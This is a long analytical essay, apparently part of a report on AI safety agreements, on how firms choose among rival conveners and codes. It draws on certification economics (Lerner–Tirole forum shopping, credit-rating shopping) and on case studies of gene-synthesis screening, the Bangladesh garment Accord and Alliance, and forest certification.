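A developer that dislikes one convener's terms may be able to sign another convener's agreement instead. Economists call this forum shopping, which means choosing the venue whose terms or judgment suit the chooser best. A second venue makes refusing easier, because a company that turns down an agreement in Washington but signs one in Paris can still say that it has made a public commitment. But forum shopping need not lead companies to the weakest terms, because a company signs to get somebody to trust it more, and an agreement that nobody respects won't achieve that.

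Economists have studied this trade-off in how companies choose standards bodies, credit-rating agencies and environmental labels. Standards bodies most resemble the conveners of AI agreements because they bring rivals together, set rules about what members must give up, and endorse the result.

### The friendliest certifier that users will believe

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, consider a sponsor, such as a company that owns the patents on a new technology and wants others to build products with it. The game has three stages:

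1. The sponsor chooses a certifier and can offer users concessions, such as free use of its patents.
2. The certifier studies the technology and decides whether to endorse it.
3. Users decide whether to adopt it.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006) restate the model in a simple form in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. Users gain a + b + c from adopting the technology, where a is the part of its appeal that everyone can see, b is its hidden quality, and c is the value of the sponsor's concessions. At the start, not even the sponsor knows b. If users adopt the technology, the sponsor earns a profit π(c), which falls as the concessions grow.

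Only the certifier learns b. It cares about the users' gain plus α times the sponsor's profit, so a certifier with α = 0 cares only about users, and a higher α means a friendlier certifier. It endorses the technology if

a + b + c + απ(c) ≥ 0.

A friendly certifier will therefore endorse some technologies that leave users slightly worse off, because it also counts the sponsor's profit. Users know this and allow for it. They adopt an endorsed technology only if

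a + c + E[b | endorsed] ≥ 0,

where E[b | endorsed] is the average hidden quality of everything that this certifier would endorse. The sponsor wants an endorsement to be as likely as possible, so it picks the highest α at which this condition still holds. That certifier is the friendliest one that users will believe.

Suppose hidden quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, the sponsor's profit is 1, and users will adopt only if average quality reaches 0.7. A certifier that passes everything above a threshold t endorses technologies with an average quality of (1 + t)/2, which reaches 0.7 when t is 0.4. A certifier that cared only about users would set its threshold at 0.7 and pass 30% of technologies. With α at 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.4 and 60% pass. With α at 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.2, the average quality is only 0.6, and users ignore the endorsement. So the sponsor chooses the certifier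 with a threshold of 0.4. The technologies users adopt then have an average quality of exactly 0.7, the minimum users would accept, so users gain nothing on average and the sponsor gets the whole benefit of the certifier's work.

Concessions give the sponsor another way to persuade users. A concession worth 0.1 to users lowers the average quality they require by 0.1, which lets the sponsor use a certifier whose threshold is 0.2 lower.

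| Average quality that users require | Chance of endorsement with no concession | Chance with a concession worth 0.1 | Most the sponsor would give up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | 100% | A fifth of its profit |
| 0.7 | 60% | 80% | A quarter |
| 0.8 | 40% | 60% | A third |

A sponsor with a weaker technology gains more from the same concession and will accept a greater loss to make it. Lerner and Tirole's general result is that sponsors of more attractive technologies choose friendlier certifiers and concede less. If AI developers chose conveners this way, the companies the public already trusted would sign the loosest agreements, and companies with damaged reputations would look for strict ones.

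Lerner and Tirole also conclude that regulation cannot improve on the sponsor's choices when a technology is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation leaves society worse off when the technology is attractive. The example suggests how. If a regulator made the sponsor use a certifier with a threshold of 0.6, endorsed technologies would average 0.8 in quality, 0.1 more than users require. The sponsor could charge users 0.1 more and they would still adopt, so they would be no better off, and fewer technologies would reach them. This welfare calculation counts only the sponsor and the users, not people whom the technology might harm without their having chosen it.

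### Two seals with different thresholds

Suppose only two certifiers exist, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6, and each awards a seal to whatever passes. The outcome depends on whether the public can tell the seals apart.

| What the public knows | Seal that sponsors choose | Share of technologies adopted | Average quality of those adopted | Public's gain per technology proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
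| Which seal is which | Strict (0.6) | 40% | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Only that there is a seal, and that sponsors shop | Lenient (0.2) | None | – | 0 |
| Only that there is a seal, which it assumes is strict | Lenient (0.2) | 80% | 0.6 | −0.08 |

If people can tell the seals apart, the lenient one is worthless, because the average quality of what it certifies is 0.6 and the public wants 0.7. Every sponsor therefore goes to the strict certifier. The public does better than it would if sponsors could choose any threshold, because sponsors would choose 0.4.

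If the seals look alike, each sponsor prefers the certifier that passes 80% of applicants to the one that passes 40%. The public would accept an unidentified seal only if at least two-thirds of sponsors had gone to the strict certifier, and none has a reason to. So a public that understands the situation stops believing any seal, including those from the strict certifier, whose threshold has not changed. The sponsors' chance of success then falls from 40% to zero.

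The public fares worst if it keeps trusting every seal. It then adopts twice as many technologies as when it could tell the seals apart, and loses an average of 0.1 on each.

The analysis so far assumes that the sponsor doesn't know the quality of its own technology. But an AI developer usually knows something about its model that outsiders don't, and its choice of certifier can reveal it. A developer that knew its quality was above 0.6 would apply for the strict seal, so people who could tell the seals apart would take a lenient one as a sign of quality between 0.2 and 0.6, or 0.4 on average. They would also be suspicious of a lenient seal if a developer could fail with the strict certifier and then go to the lenient one without disclosing the failure. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) examines why certifiers so often keep failures secret. Applicants want to avoid the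 stigma of rejection, and secrecy can also give a certifier market power by increasing the stigma of holding a lower-tier seal.

A limited choice of conveners can also change the written terms. If only the lenient certifier existed, a sponsor could still win users over by adding a concession worth 0.1, because an average quality of 0.6 would then be enough. More generally, Lerner and Tirole find that a sponsor has to concede more than it would like when it cannot get its preferred certifier. A lenient convener might therefore have demanding written rules, because its endorsement would otherwise persuade nobody.

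### The rules of about sixty standards bodies

The concessions in Chiao and colleagues' data concern patents. Once manufacturers have built products around a standard, the owner of a patent that the standard requires can charge much more than before. Chiao and colleagues describe how the Video Electronics Standards Association adopted a design for a part that speeds up graphics in personal computers. Company representatives had certified that they knew of no patents on the design. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that, after manufacturers had sold 1.4 million computers that used it, Dell began telling them that they were infringing its patent. Dell settled in 1995 and agreed not to enforce the patent. Standards bodies try to prevent such disputes by making members promise in advance to license their patents, either free or on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, or to disclose which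 patents they hold.

To test the prediction about concessions, Chiao and colleagues collected the rules of nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in computing, electronics and telecommunications. They gave each body a score from 0 to 4 for friendliness to sponsors, with a point for each of these features:

- It is a special interest group, often a small body that firms join by invitation.
- All its members are corporations.
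- It approves standards by simple majority.
- It was founded after 1995.

They also scored the concessions that each body demanded, giving points for licensing promises and for a binding way to settle disputes.

The friendlier bodies demanded less. The correlation between the two scores was −0.53. Bodies that required free licenses had an average friendliness score of 0.6, compared with 1.6 for the rest. In a regression on 55 bodies, the coefficient on friendliness was −1.13, or −1.36 after allowing for differences between technologies. Each extra point of friendliness thus cut the odds that a body had a higher concession score by about two-thirds, or three-quarters with the allowance for technology. Both results are statistically significant. (The paper labels the figures in brackets beside its coefficients as t-statistics, but they make sense only as standard errors.)

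The study supports the pattern that Lerner and Tirole predicted but gives less support to their explanation. Chiao and colleagues did not observe any company choosing between bodies, and a group of patent owners that wrote its own rules would probably favor patent owners even if no company made such a choice. To test the explanation, they also checked whether friendlier bodies work in more mature technical fields, where standards should appeal more to users. The average friendliness score was 1.7 in mature fields and 1.1 in the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The paper's regression on the same question is inconclusive because the text reports a positive relationship and the table prints a negative coefficient. The sample also leaves out bodies that had already failed, and the scores reflect written rules, which courts do not always enforce.

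Chiao and colleagues extended the theory to fields with few standards bodies. In those fields, friendly bodies may have to demand large concessions to make weak technologies credible, while user-friendly bodies may ask for little to attract strong ones. The expected relationship could then weaken or even reverse. When they split the sample at the median number of competing bodies, the coefficient was −1.55 in crowded fields and −1.32 in the others. They emphasize that the model fits the crowded fields better, but the gap between the coefficients is far smaller than the margin of error. The typical body in this sample had more than a dozen others in its field, whereas AI developers have had only a handful of conveners to choose from, so the friendliest AI convener may not have the weakest text.

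Comparing bodies on a single term can also mislead. Among bodies that made members disclose their patents, 5% required free licenses, compared with 38% of bodies without a disclosure rule. A manufacturer promised free use of patents has little need to know which ones exist, so one protection can replace the other. Similarly, an AI agreement with weak rules on publishing test results might make up for them by letting outside evaluators into the company.

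### The IEEE's patent policy of 2015

In 2015, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose standards include Wi-Fi, made its rules less favorable to patent owners. The aftermath gives a rough idea of how participants respond when an established convener tightens its terms.

When somebody tells the IEEE that a proposed standard may need a patent, the IEEE asks the patent's owner for a letter of assurance about licensing. The request must be made "without coercion", as the IEEE's outside lawyer explained in Intellectual Property Watch's *IEEE Patent Policy Changes Seek To Put Brakes On Surging Litigation* (2016). The owner can promise to license the patent free or at a reasonable rate, or promise not to enforce it. It can also say that it knows of no essential patent, according to *IEEE 2015 IPR Policy* by the patent-licensing company Sisvel. It can instead send a negative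 letter, which declines to give any assurance, or not reply.

The 2015 policy defined a "reasonable rate" and limited when a patent owner could ask a court to block sales of a product that used the patent. According to Essential Patent Blog's *U.S. Dept. of Justice issues business review letter giving green light* (2015), the policy set no maximum royalty, and it recommended but did not require certain factors for calculating the rate. It also left existing letters in force and did not require patent owners to replace them.

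The two sides disagree about what followed and use different measures, with critics counting letters. An article on JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, found that 14 of the 15 ordinary letters in the first quarter of 2021 offered licenses under the pre-2015 policy. Of the nine letters the IEEE accepted over roughly the next two quarters, three were negative and one used the old policy. The article concludes that 75% of that year's submitters had rejected the new policy. IPWatchdog (2019) had reported delays in some standards groups and significant effects on the letters.

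Supporters of the change cite the number of technical contributions. Patent Progress, a site run by a trade association of technology companies, says contributions to IEEE standards had been declining before the change and began to rise again after it. It also says most participants were happy with the policy, and that the complaints came mainly from companies that depended on high license fees.

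Both accounts could be true. An engineer can keep proposing improvements to Wi-Fi while her employer's lawyers refuse to sign the new licensing terms. The 75% figure rests on only 24 letters, and the share that used the old policy fell from 93% in the first quarter to 11% in the later period. Letters also differ greatly in how many patents they cover. Contributions may have risen because interest in wireless technology was growing. Neither side compares the IEEE with a similar body that kept its policy over the same years, so it is hard to say how much of this the policy caused.

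The letters do show an option that the Lerner–Tirole model leaves out. Patent owners who disliked the new terms could stay in the IEEE, and so keep their influence over Wi-Fi, while offering their patents on the old terms or offering no assurance. The IEEE had in effect created a second forum within itself. A convener who revises an AI agreement could make the same mistake by letting earlier signatories choose which version they follow.

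A refusal in one forum can also cause problems in another. International standards bodies, which have their own patent rules, adopt the IEEE's Wi-Fi standards as part of the 8802 series. JD Supra's *Is this what awaits?* argues that these bodies should suspend any standard in the series for which a patent owner has sent the IEEE a negative letter. If they did, a standard could lose its international status because of one company's refusal.

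The US Justice Department approved the policy in 2015 but in 2020 encouraged the IEEE to consider updating it. The IEEE asked participants for their views and in 2022 adopted a revision that gave patent owners more freedom over royalties and court orders. The IEEE may have made this change because patent owners had withheld their letters or because the government had changed its position.

### Shopping for a credit rating

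A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate them. It can ask several agencies for ratings and publish only the ones it likes. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that this can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest.

Suppose a bond deserves a score of 50, and each agency's honest estimate is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A single agency gives 50 on average. If the issuer asks two agencies and publishes the higher estimate, investors see 60 three times in four and 40 otherwise, an average of 55. With four agencies, the average is nearly 59. No agency has lowered its standards, so investigators would find nothing wrong at any one of them. Investors who knew how many agencies the issuer had approached could correct for the bias, but the investors in Skreta and Veldkamp's model don't make that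 correction.

The bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. If their errors were only 2 points, choosing the more favorable of two estimates would add 1 point. Issuers therefore gain most from shopping when a product is complex and its evaluators use unproven methods. Both are true of frontier AI models and the tests of how they could be misused.

In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model (*The Credit Ratings Game*, 2010), the agencies can lie as well. An agency gets paid only if the issuer publishes its rating, so it earns nothing from a bad one. But if it gives a good rating to an investment it believes is bad, it loses its reputation if the investment defaults. If its assessments are right 80% of the time and a quarter of bad investments default, a lie has a 20% chance of being exposed. An agency whose reputation is worth 100 will then lie for any fee above 20.

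Competition has two opposing effects on this temptation, and either could be larger. A second good rating raises an investment's price less than the first does, so competing agencies can charge less and gain less from each lie. But they also share future business, so each agency's reputation is worth less to it.

Bolton and colleagues find that two rating agencies can serve investors worse than one, even if all of them are honest. In their model, sophisticated investors suspect that a missing rating was bad, while trusting investors take any published rating at face value. When two equally accurate agencies disagree, their reports cancel out, so a well-informed investor would not put in extra money. But the issuer publishes only the good report, and trusting investors put in more. With a single agency, the issuer has no second report to publish instead. In a two-period version of the model,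 where an agency's reputation depends on the profits it can expect later, the single agency does better whatever values the other quantities take.

Some evidence from real ratings fits the model. Bolton and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell where the third large agency, Fitch, posed a greater competitive threat to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. They also cite research in which agencies rated the products of large issuers more favorably. We can't tell from these comparisons whether the agencies lied more or the issuers hid more.

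That distinction matters for choosing a remedy. An agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main agencies required issuers to pay for a rating before seeing it. In the model, this removes the agencies' reason to lie, but an issuer can still withhold a bad rating. Bolton and colleagues therefore want agencies to disclose every rating that an issuer requests. They also warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee may do less careful work, so somebody would have to oversee its methods. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that developers announce each outside evaluation when they commission it, so that they could not drop an unfavorable one unnoticed.

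### When competition raises standards

Competition can also make sellers of information more honest. In an earlier model by the same three economists, from 2007, banks advise customers about the banks' own products. Competition reduces overselling in that model because a bank can set itself apart from its rivals by telling customers truthfully which product suits them. Rating agencies have less reason to set themselves apart because an issuer can buy ratings from more than one agency.

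Certifiers can likewise compete by being strict. Two certifiers with the same threshold can compete only on fees, so one may prefer to raise its threshold and serve the best products. This works if buyers can recognize the stricter seal and will pay more for it. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) write in *Certifying New Technologies* that a standards body certifies effectively if and only if it gives enough weight to users' interests.

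An additional label can do harm even when everyone understands the labels. Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, compare a label run by an environmental group with one run by the industry. They find that, even with no certification errors, the two labels together can produce a smaller environmental benefit than the environmental group's label alone. A weaker label attracts producers who would not have met the stricter standard, but also some who would have.

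Suppose a strict label requires each member factory to cut its pollution by 10 tonnes, and four factories out of ten join, for a total cut of 40 tonnes. An industry label then appears that requires a cut of only 4 tonnes. If five of the remaining factories join it and nobody leaves the strict label, the total rises to 60 tonnes. If the strict label's four members also switch, nine factories cut 4 tonnes each, and the total falls to 36. Each newcomer adds 4 tonnes and each switch removes 6, so the second label increases the total only if it attracts more than three newcomers for every two factories that switch.

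The effect of a weaker AI agreement likewise depends on what each company would otherwise have signed. Xiaomi or Samsung signing a modest pledge might be pure gain if neither would have accepted anything stricter. If Anthropic signed the same pledge instead of a strict one, the loss could outweigh both gains.

The number of seals a buyer asks for also matters a lot. Suppose two honest certifiers each judge a product correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

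| What the buyer requires | Unsafe products that qualify | Safe products that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| The seal of the only certifier | 20% | 80% |
| A seal from either of two certifiers | 36% | 96% |
| Seals from both | 4% | 64% |

Adding a second certifier nearly doubles the share of unsafe products that qualify if buyers accept either seal, but cuts that share by four-fifths if buyers require both. Requiring both also excludes more than a third of safe products, which is a serious drawback when the product is useful. A government that buys AI systems could choose either rule for its purchasing without changing any convener's text.

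In all these models, buyers keep standards up by refusing to buy when a seal is too weak. An AI model's customers may not be strict enough, because they bear only part of the harm it could do. Suppose the public as a whole would accept the model's risks only if average quality reached 0.7, while customers would buy at 0.55. The developer can then choose a certifier with a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.4. Its customers will trust the seal, and by their own standards they will be right to. An insurer that had to pay for the wider damage would want a higher threshold, and so would a government that expected voters to blame it.

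## Industries with two rival codes: gene synthesis, garments and timber

Conveners of rival codes respond to each other, whereas Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping has a company choose among certifiers whose standards stay fixed. The convener of a strict code may loosen it to keep members from leaving, or the convener of a lax code may tighten it because critics compare it with the strict one. Gene-synthesis companies, clothing retailers and timber producers have each had two codes for the same hazard, and the effects went in different directions.

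### Gene synthesis

About 50 companies worldwide make genes to order for laboratories. Most customers want them for basic research or vaccines, but by 2005 scientists had used synthetic DNA to make the polio virus and the 1918 influenza virus. Maurer (2017), in *The New Self-Governance*, describes the resulting fear that terrorists or rogue states could do the same with smallpox. In 2006, Guardian reporters bought fragments of smallpox DNA by mail order. Oye (2012), in *Public Sector Governance of Emerging Risks*, thinks the industry would probably not have acted without their story.

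Seven leading suppliers formed a consortium that summer and worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA*. In April 2007, five German companies founded another group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). Its members agreed not to compete on biosecurity, and by mid-2008 had circulated a draft code for checking customers and orders.

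Most companies had a human expert look at any order that raised an alarm. The two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and Geneart of Germany, then proposed replacing the expert with a cheaper automated check. Stephen Maurer, who teaches law and public policy at Berkeley, told Nature News in 2009 that the contest was "a race to the bottom" in which one company with a lower standard could drag down the rest (reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Keeping genes out of terrorists’ hands*). Other companies objected that the proposal was less capable than their existing screening, and by September its supporters had backed off. They began meeting other large suppliers in secret rather than joining the IASB.

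The IASB finished its code in November 2009 at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with US officials and possible signatories in the room. Lok reports in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that the visiting companies said little. Geneart's representative would say only that his company was evaluating how the code fitted its own processes. Two weeks later, Geneart, DNA2.0 and three other suppliers announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with its own protocol.

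The two texts were "remarkably similar" (Issues in Science and Technology), and both kept a role for human experts. The groups differed mainly in who controlled the rules. Any firm could help draft the IASB's code, whereas the IGSC's five founders, which had more than 80% of the world market, wrote theirs alone. The founders urged every supplier to adopt their protocol but invited only companies with "significant business in gene synthesis" to join them (IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*). Smaller firms worried that nobody would consider their interests when the IGSC revised its rules. The large firms had a similar worry about the IASB. Geneart and Blue Heron, both IGSC founders, declined to sign the IASB's code because it left technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies.

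The largest suppliers started with a cheaper proposal but ended with a protocol much like the IASB's, so the rivalry did not produce the race to the bottom that Maurer had feared. Maurer's 2017 account partly credits the rivalry for this, because a contest between codes can reveal facts that a hearing cannot. Suppliers had argued over whether they could afford human review. Once some of them adopted it and stayed in business, their competitors could see, or at least should have seen, that it was affordable.

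Maurer helped to formulate the IASB code, so he is not a neutral witness. The texts may also have matched because both groups wrote down what most of the industry already did. Geneart and Blue Heron both told Lok that their existing practice differed little from the IASB's code. Blue Heron's chief scientific officer, John Mulligan, predicted that the companies might not all sign the same document but that "it's going to come to the same thing". The IASB's draft probably helped to stop the two largest firms from making a cheaper method respectable, but there is little evidence that it raised anyone's standard.

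Customers had less influence than one might expect. The drug company AstraZeneca, one of the industry's biggest buyers, sent an observer to the IASB's meeting. It plainly wanted suppliers to regulate themselves, but according to Maurer it "scrupulously avoided endorsing any specific level of effort". This ruled out doing nothing but let suppliers decide how much to do. Customers' wishes may still have mattered abroad. Within weeks two large Chinese suppliers announced that they would follow the IASB's code, and Maurer presumes they wanted to keep their access to Western drug companies.

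Besides drafting its code, the IASB planned to certify firms every year and give those that complied a seal to display on their websites. It also intended to investigate complaints and perhaps send test orders to see whether firms checked them. It planned these measures because it expected large customers to distrust a promise alone.

A third convener, the US government, then changed the outcome. In late November 2009, it published voluntary draft guidelines that relied on a cheaper, less capable check than either industry code. Maurer says that the American firms had lobbied heavily for them. Many executives now argued that further private rules were unnecessary because their companies already did more than the government asked, and internal work on stronger standards essentially stopped. A participant at a January 2010 workshop warned that companies that had wanted fast, cheap checks would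 embrace the government's version and that the others would follow to stay competitive.

The feared collapse did not happen, and by 2012 firms in both groups appeared to follow the government's guidance. Their managers gave Oye several reasons. Few customers had left, and suppliers could blame delays on the guidance by describing it to customers as a requirement. Managers also feared lawsuits and regulation if they ignored it and something went wrong. Cost mattered less than the earlier argument implied. The IASB's code could require a biologist with a doctorate to spend up to two hours on an order, when the average order cost about $10,000. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is at most 2% of the average price, and only some orders needed it, though Maurer calls it a significant burden.

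Oye's evidence comes from industry managers and a closed meeting in Heidelberg, and it is about the government's guidance, the weakest of the three texts. It doesn't establish that firms kept the stricter parts of their own codes.

The IGSC's protocol is still in use. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes that it closely mirrors voluntary government guidance and that many suppliers now want screening to be mandatory. A mandate would suit companies that already pay for screening and whose competitors don't. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require screening (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*).

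### Garments after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, a building housing several garment factories collapsed in Savar, near Dhaka, Bangladesh. Reinecke and Donaghey put the death toll at 1,129 garment workers. Auditors working under earlier corporate codes had visited factories in the building without warning about its structure.

Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, convened the first response, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. They already had a draft because, before the disaster, they had asked clothing companies to sign a similar agreement that would take effect once four had signed. Only two had agreed, PVH of the United States and Tchibo of Germany. After the collapse, refusing became far more embarrassing. The unions set a deadline in mid-May, and about 40 companies, most of them European, signed within weeks, though the terms had changed little.

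Gap and Walmart did not sign because they objected to the legal liability. In July, they and other North American retailers set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Former US senators George Mitchell and Olympia Snowe mediated the talks. Mitchell was an experienced mediator who had chaired the negotiations that ended most of the violence in Northern Ireland. But the unions were not a party to the talks, so they did not benefit from having a mediator who was neutral among the retailers.

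Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats on the Accord's steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, provided a neutral chair. Unions could take a company that broke its promises to binding arbitration. Companies also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs. The Daily Star's *Thinking beyond Accord and Alliance* criticizes the Alliance for leaving brands in control of inspections and repair loans, and for having no independent worker representatives. According to the article, Gap and Walmart preferred the Alliance because it protected them from lawsuits that third parties could have brought under the Accord. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) treats the Accord as industrial democracy and the Alliance as corporate social responsibility. Calling the Accord industrial democracy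 may be somewhat generous, since few of the factories had a functioning union.

The figures below are approximate and come from the two organizations' own reporting.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | Two global union federations | North American retailers, with two mediators |
| Companies | About 220 | 29 |
| Union signatories | Two global federations and their Bangladeshi affiliates | None |
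| Final say in a dispute | Arbitrators | The Alliance's board |
| Factories covered | About 1,600 | About 650 at the end |
| Required repairs completed | 85% by mid-2018, 90% by the end of that year | 93% by the end of 2018 |

The voluntary Alliance completed about the same share of repairs as the binding Accord, or slightly more. This counts against the view that arbitration made the Accord more effective, but the percentages aren't directly comparable. They count repairs, so installing a missing exit sign can count as much as strengthening a weak column. The Accord also covered more than twice as many factories. The Alliance's figure leaves out more than 170 factories that it suspended for moving too slowly. If 170 suspended factories had each finished 40% of their repairs, including them would lower the figure from 93% to about 82%.

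Early on, the two schemes agreed on common technical standards for inspections, with help from Bangladeshi engineers. A few hundred factories sold to members of both, and each scheme could accept the other's inspection of a shared factory. The owner of a shared factory therefore didn't have to satisfy two sets of engineers with different ideas about a safe column, and couldn't pick the more lenient set. The rivals acted almost as one convener on technical standards, but they differed widely on enforcement and the role of unions.

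The overlap helped critics as well. In November 2016, four labor-rights groups compared the Alliance's progress ratings with the Accord's published inspection records for 175 factories that both schemes covered. They found that some factories the Alliance described as on track still lacked safe exits or working fire alarms. All four groups had signed the Accord as witnesses, so they were not neutral, but anyone could check their work because the ratings and records covered the same buildings.

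Arbitration did affect individual companies. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands for allegedly failing to get repairs done on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of which went to fixing factories. No Alliance member faced a comparable claim from workers. The Accord's arbitration clause probably also strengthened the Alliance, because its members had publicly said they could achieve the same results without one and would have been embarrassed to fall far behind. The Alliance's effect on the Accord is harder to judge. Without the Alliance, Walmart and Gap might eventually have signed the Accord, or they might have offered only their own separate programs, as Gap had done in 2012.

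The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as its founders had planned. The Accord's signatories wanted to stay, but factory owners and the Bangladeshi government resisted. In 2020 a national body of brands, owners and unions took over the inspections. Brands and unions signed a successor to the Accord in 2021 that kept binding arbitration, but Walmart and Gap again did not join.

### Timber

Forest certification began after states failed to agree on a binding convention to protect forests at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit. Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007), in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards*, describe how leading environmental groups turned to labels on timber instead. The World Wildlife Fund organized the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which dates from 1993. Austrian officials paid for much of the early work after an attempt at formal regulation failed.

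The FSC divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers, each split between richer and poorer countries. All six groups must approve a measure. This reassured campaigners, but Maurer points out that the voting rules made timber suppliers a permanent minority. Activists then shamed large retailers into asking for FSC timber. In 1999, the home-improvement chain Home Depot said it intended to move in the long term to suppliers who followed rules that only the FSC then met. By 2002, companies with about a quarter of the US market had said they preferred the FSC.

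Producers who disliked the FSC built their own schemes. The American Forest & Paper Association started the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the mid-1990s. In 1999, European forest owners founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which recognizes national schemes, including the American one. The PEFC drew on the same diplomatic principles as the FSC but interpreted them much more narrowly.

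The two sides then became more alike. A certification scheme needs landowners to supply the wood and buyers to want it, so each scheme had to win over the other's supporters. The American industry scheme at first let companies report on their own compliance, but later added outside audits, a label and board members from beyond the industry. In a 2010 study, the sociologist Christine Overdevest attributes much of the tightening to public comparisons by campaigners and buyers, which made the industry schemes look weak and led their managers to fix the most embarrassing gaps. The FSC also changed, making certification simpler and cheaper for small landowners.

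A strict code can converge with a lax one by loosening, so convergence alone doesn't show whether forests got better protection. Suppose the FSC's demands start at 10 and the PEFC's at 2, and later stand at 9 and 5. Maurer reports that the PEFC covers about twice as much forest as the FSC. With that split, the average demand on a certified forest rises from 4.7 to 6.3, even though the FSC's code has loosened. If the PEFC had started with no forest and taken all its land from the FSC, the same changes would have lowered the average from 10 to 6.3.

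Forest standards can also cover the same subjects without being equally strict. In their 2020 comparison of American forest standards, Devin Judge-Lord, Constance McDermott and Benjamin Cashore distinguish how many subjects a standard covers, how specific its rules are and how much it requires. If one scheme forbade logging within 30 meters of a stream and another required only a written policy on streams, a comparison of the subjects covered would count them as a match. Findings of convergence in timber are therefore good evidence that the industry schemes could no longer omit a subject, but weaker evidence that they required the same of landowners as the rival schemes did.

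Both schemes still exist. Maurer cites industry observers who complain that the conflict uses money the schemes could spend on certifying new forests. When he wrote, about a tenth of the world's forests had at least one certificate. Most of that land was in Europe and North America, although the campaign had begun with tropical forests. Home-improvement chains could press large timber companies to join, but homebuilders kept buying from small landowners at the lowest available price.

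Timber is also a poor guide to other industries. In clothing, several bodies had been setting rival labor standards for years before Rana Plaza, and they did not merge. Fransen's *Why do private governance organizations not converge* (2011) argues that this competition weakens voluntary schemes, and looks to politics and institutions to explain why they stay separate. In the dispute between the Accord and the Alliance, for example, engineers could agree on the strength of a column, but no technical finding could settle whether unions should have the power to take a retailer to arbitration.

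Fransen (2018), in *Fragmented or cohesive transnational private regulation of sustainability standards*, compares clothing and forestry, which have competing schemes, with chemicals and electronics, which have a more unified pattern. Fransen attributes the difference to both the character of the industry and the design of the first scheme. The FSC fits this explanation, since its founders gave producers too few votes to block anything, and producers therefore had a reason to start a rival scheme. In chemicals, the producers' own association ran Responsible Care without sanctions, so members had no reason to leave, and the industry may have stayed unified just because the first convener asked for little.

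Creating a body to coordinate rival codes doesn't necessarily end the rivalry. Fransen finds that coalitions with different priorities also build the bodies meant to coordinate private standards, so the original dispute can reappear among those bodies. European food retailers had a simpler version of this problem. In 2004, thirteen of them tried to replace three regional safety standards with a single new one, but it became a fourth standard alongside them.

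### Buyers, critics and the cost of belonging to both

Large buyers affected whether suppliers joined any code at all. Maurer explains why these buyers need not be unanimous. Suppose a market buys 100 units a year and a supplier needs to sell 25 to cover its fixed costs. If buyers of 80 units insist on a code, the remaining 20 units cannot keep a non-complying supplier in business, so the whole industry adopts the code. If buyers of only 60 insist, the other 40 can support a supplier that ignores it. American homebuilders fit the second case, since many small landowners were willing to sell to them.

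But buyers raised a code's standards only when they knew enough to ask for a particular code. Home Depot's preference for the FSC gave landowners a reason to accept its terms and the industry schemes a reason to imitate them. AstraZeneca asked for self-regulation in general, so the suppliers decided what it should contain. The garment brands were themselves the buyers, and shoppers would have struggled to tell from a shirt which scheme had inspected the factory.

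Critics who compared the codes did more than buyers to keep them from weakening. The gene-synthesis firms dropped their cheaper proposal after other companies judged it against existing practice, and the American forestry scheme tightened its rules after campaigners published comparisons. Comparing texts is fairly easy, but the 2016 study in Bangladesh could compare conduct because two inspectors had reported publicly on the same buildings. Auditors under the White House accord report to each company's own board, so comparing the accord's text with the Paris Call's would not show an outsider whether either agreement had changed what OpenAI does.

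When a supplier can easily belong to both codes, it puts less pressure on a convener by threatening to leave. Buyers can ask for both codes, so fewer suppliers defect to the lax one and the rivalry does less damage. By the end of the 2010s, more than 80 million hectares of forest had both FSC and PEFC certificates. Common inspections similarly let a Bangladeshi factory serve both groups of retailers. Easy double membership doesn't remove the reasons for starting a rival code, however. A firm could have followed both gene-synthesis codes with little extra effort because they were so alike, but the large suppliers kept a separate one because they wanted control of future revisions.

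These three cases do not show that an industry does better with two codes than with one. They are well known because both codes in each industry lasted long enough for people to argue about them. Researchers would be much less likely to study a rival code that failed in its first year or quietly drew away a stricter code's members. Each industry also acted after a shock or a public failure, which could have raised standards regardless of the number of conveners.

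Results have varied widely among industries with one dominant code. After newspapers reported that tuna fishermen were killing dolphins, the processor StarKist worked out a standard with the campaign group Earth Island, and its two main competitors adopted identical policies almost immediately. The three companies had 84% of American canned tuna sales. Maurer reports that dolphin deaths from fishing had fallen from 80,000 a year to 3,000 by 2007, without a serious rival code to push the standard up. American diplomatic pressure and legislation also helped, though he thinks their effect was relatively small. Responsible Care had no serious rival either, and its early results were much weaker.

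## Several conveners at once: delay, duplication and insurance

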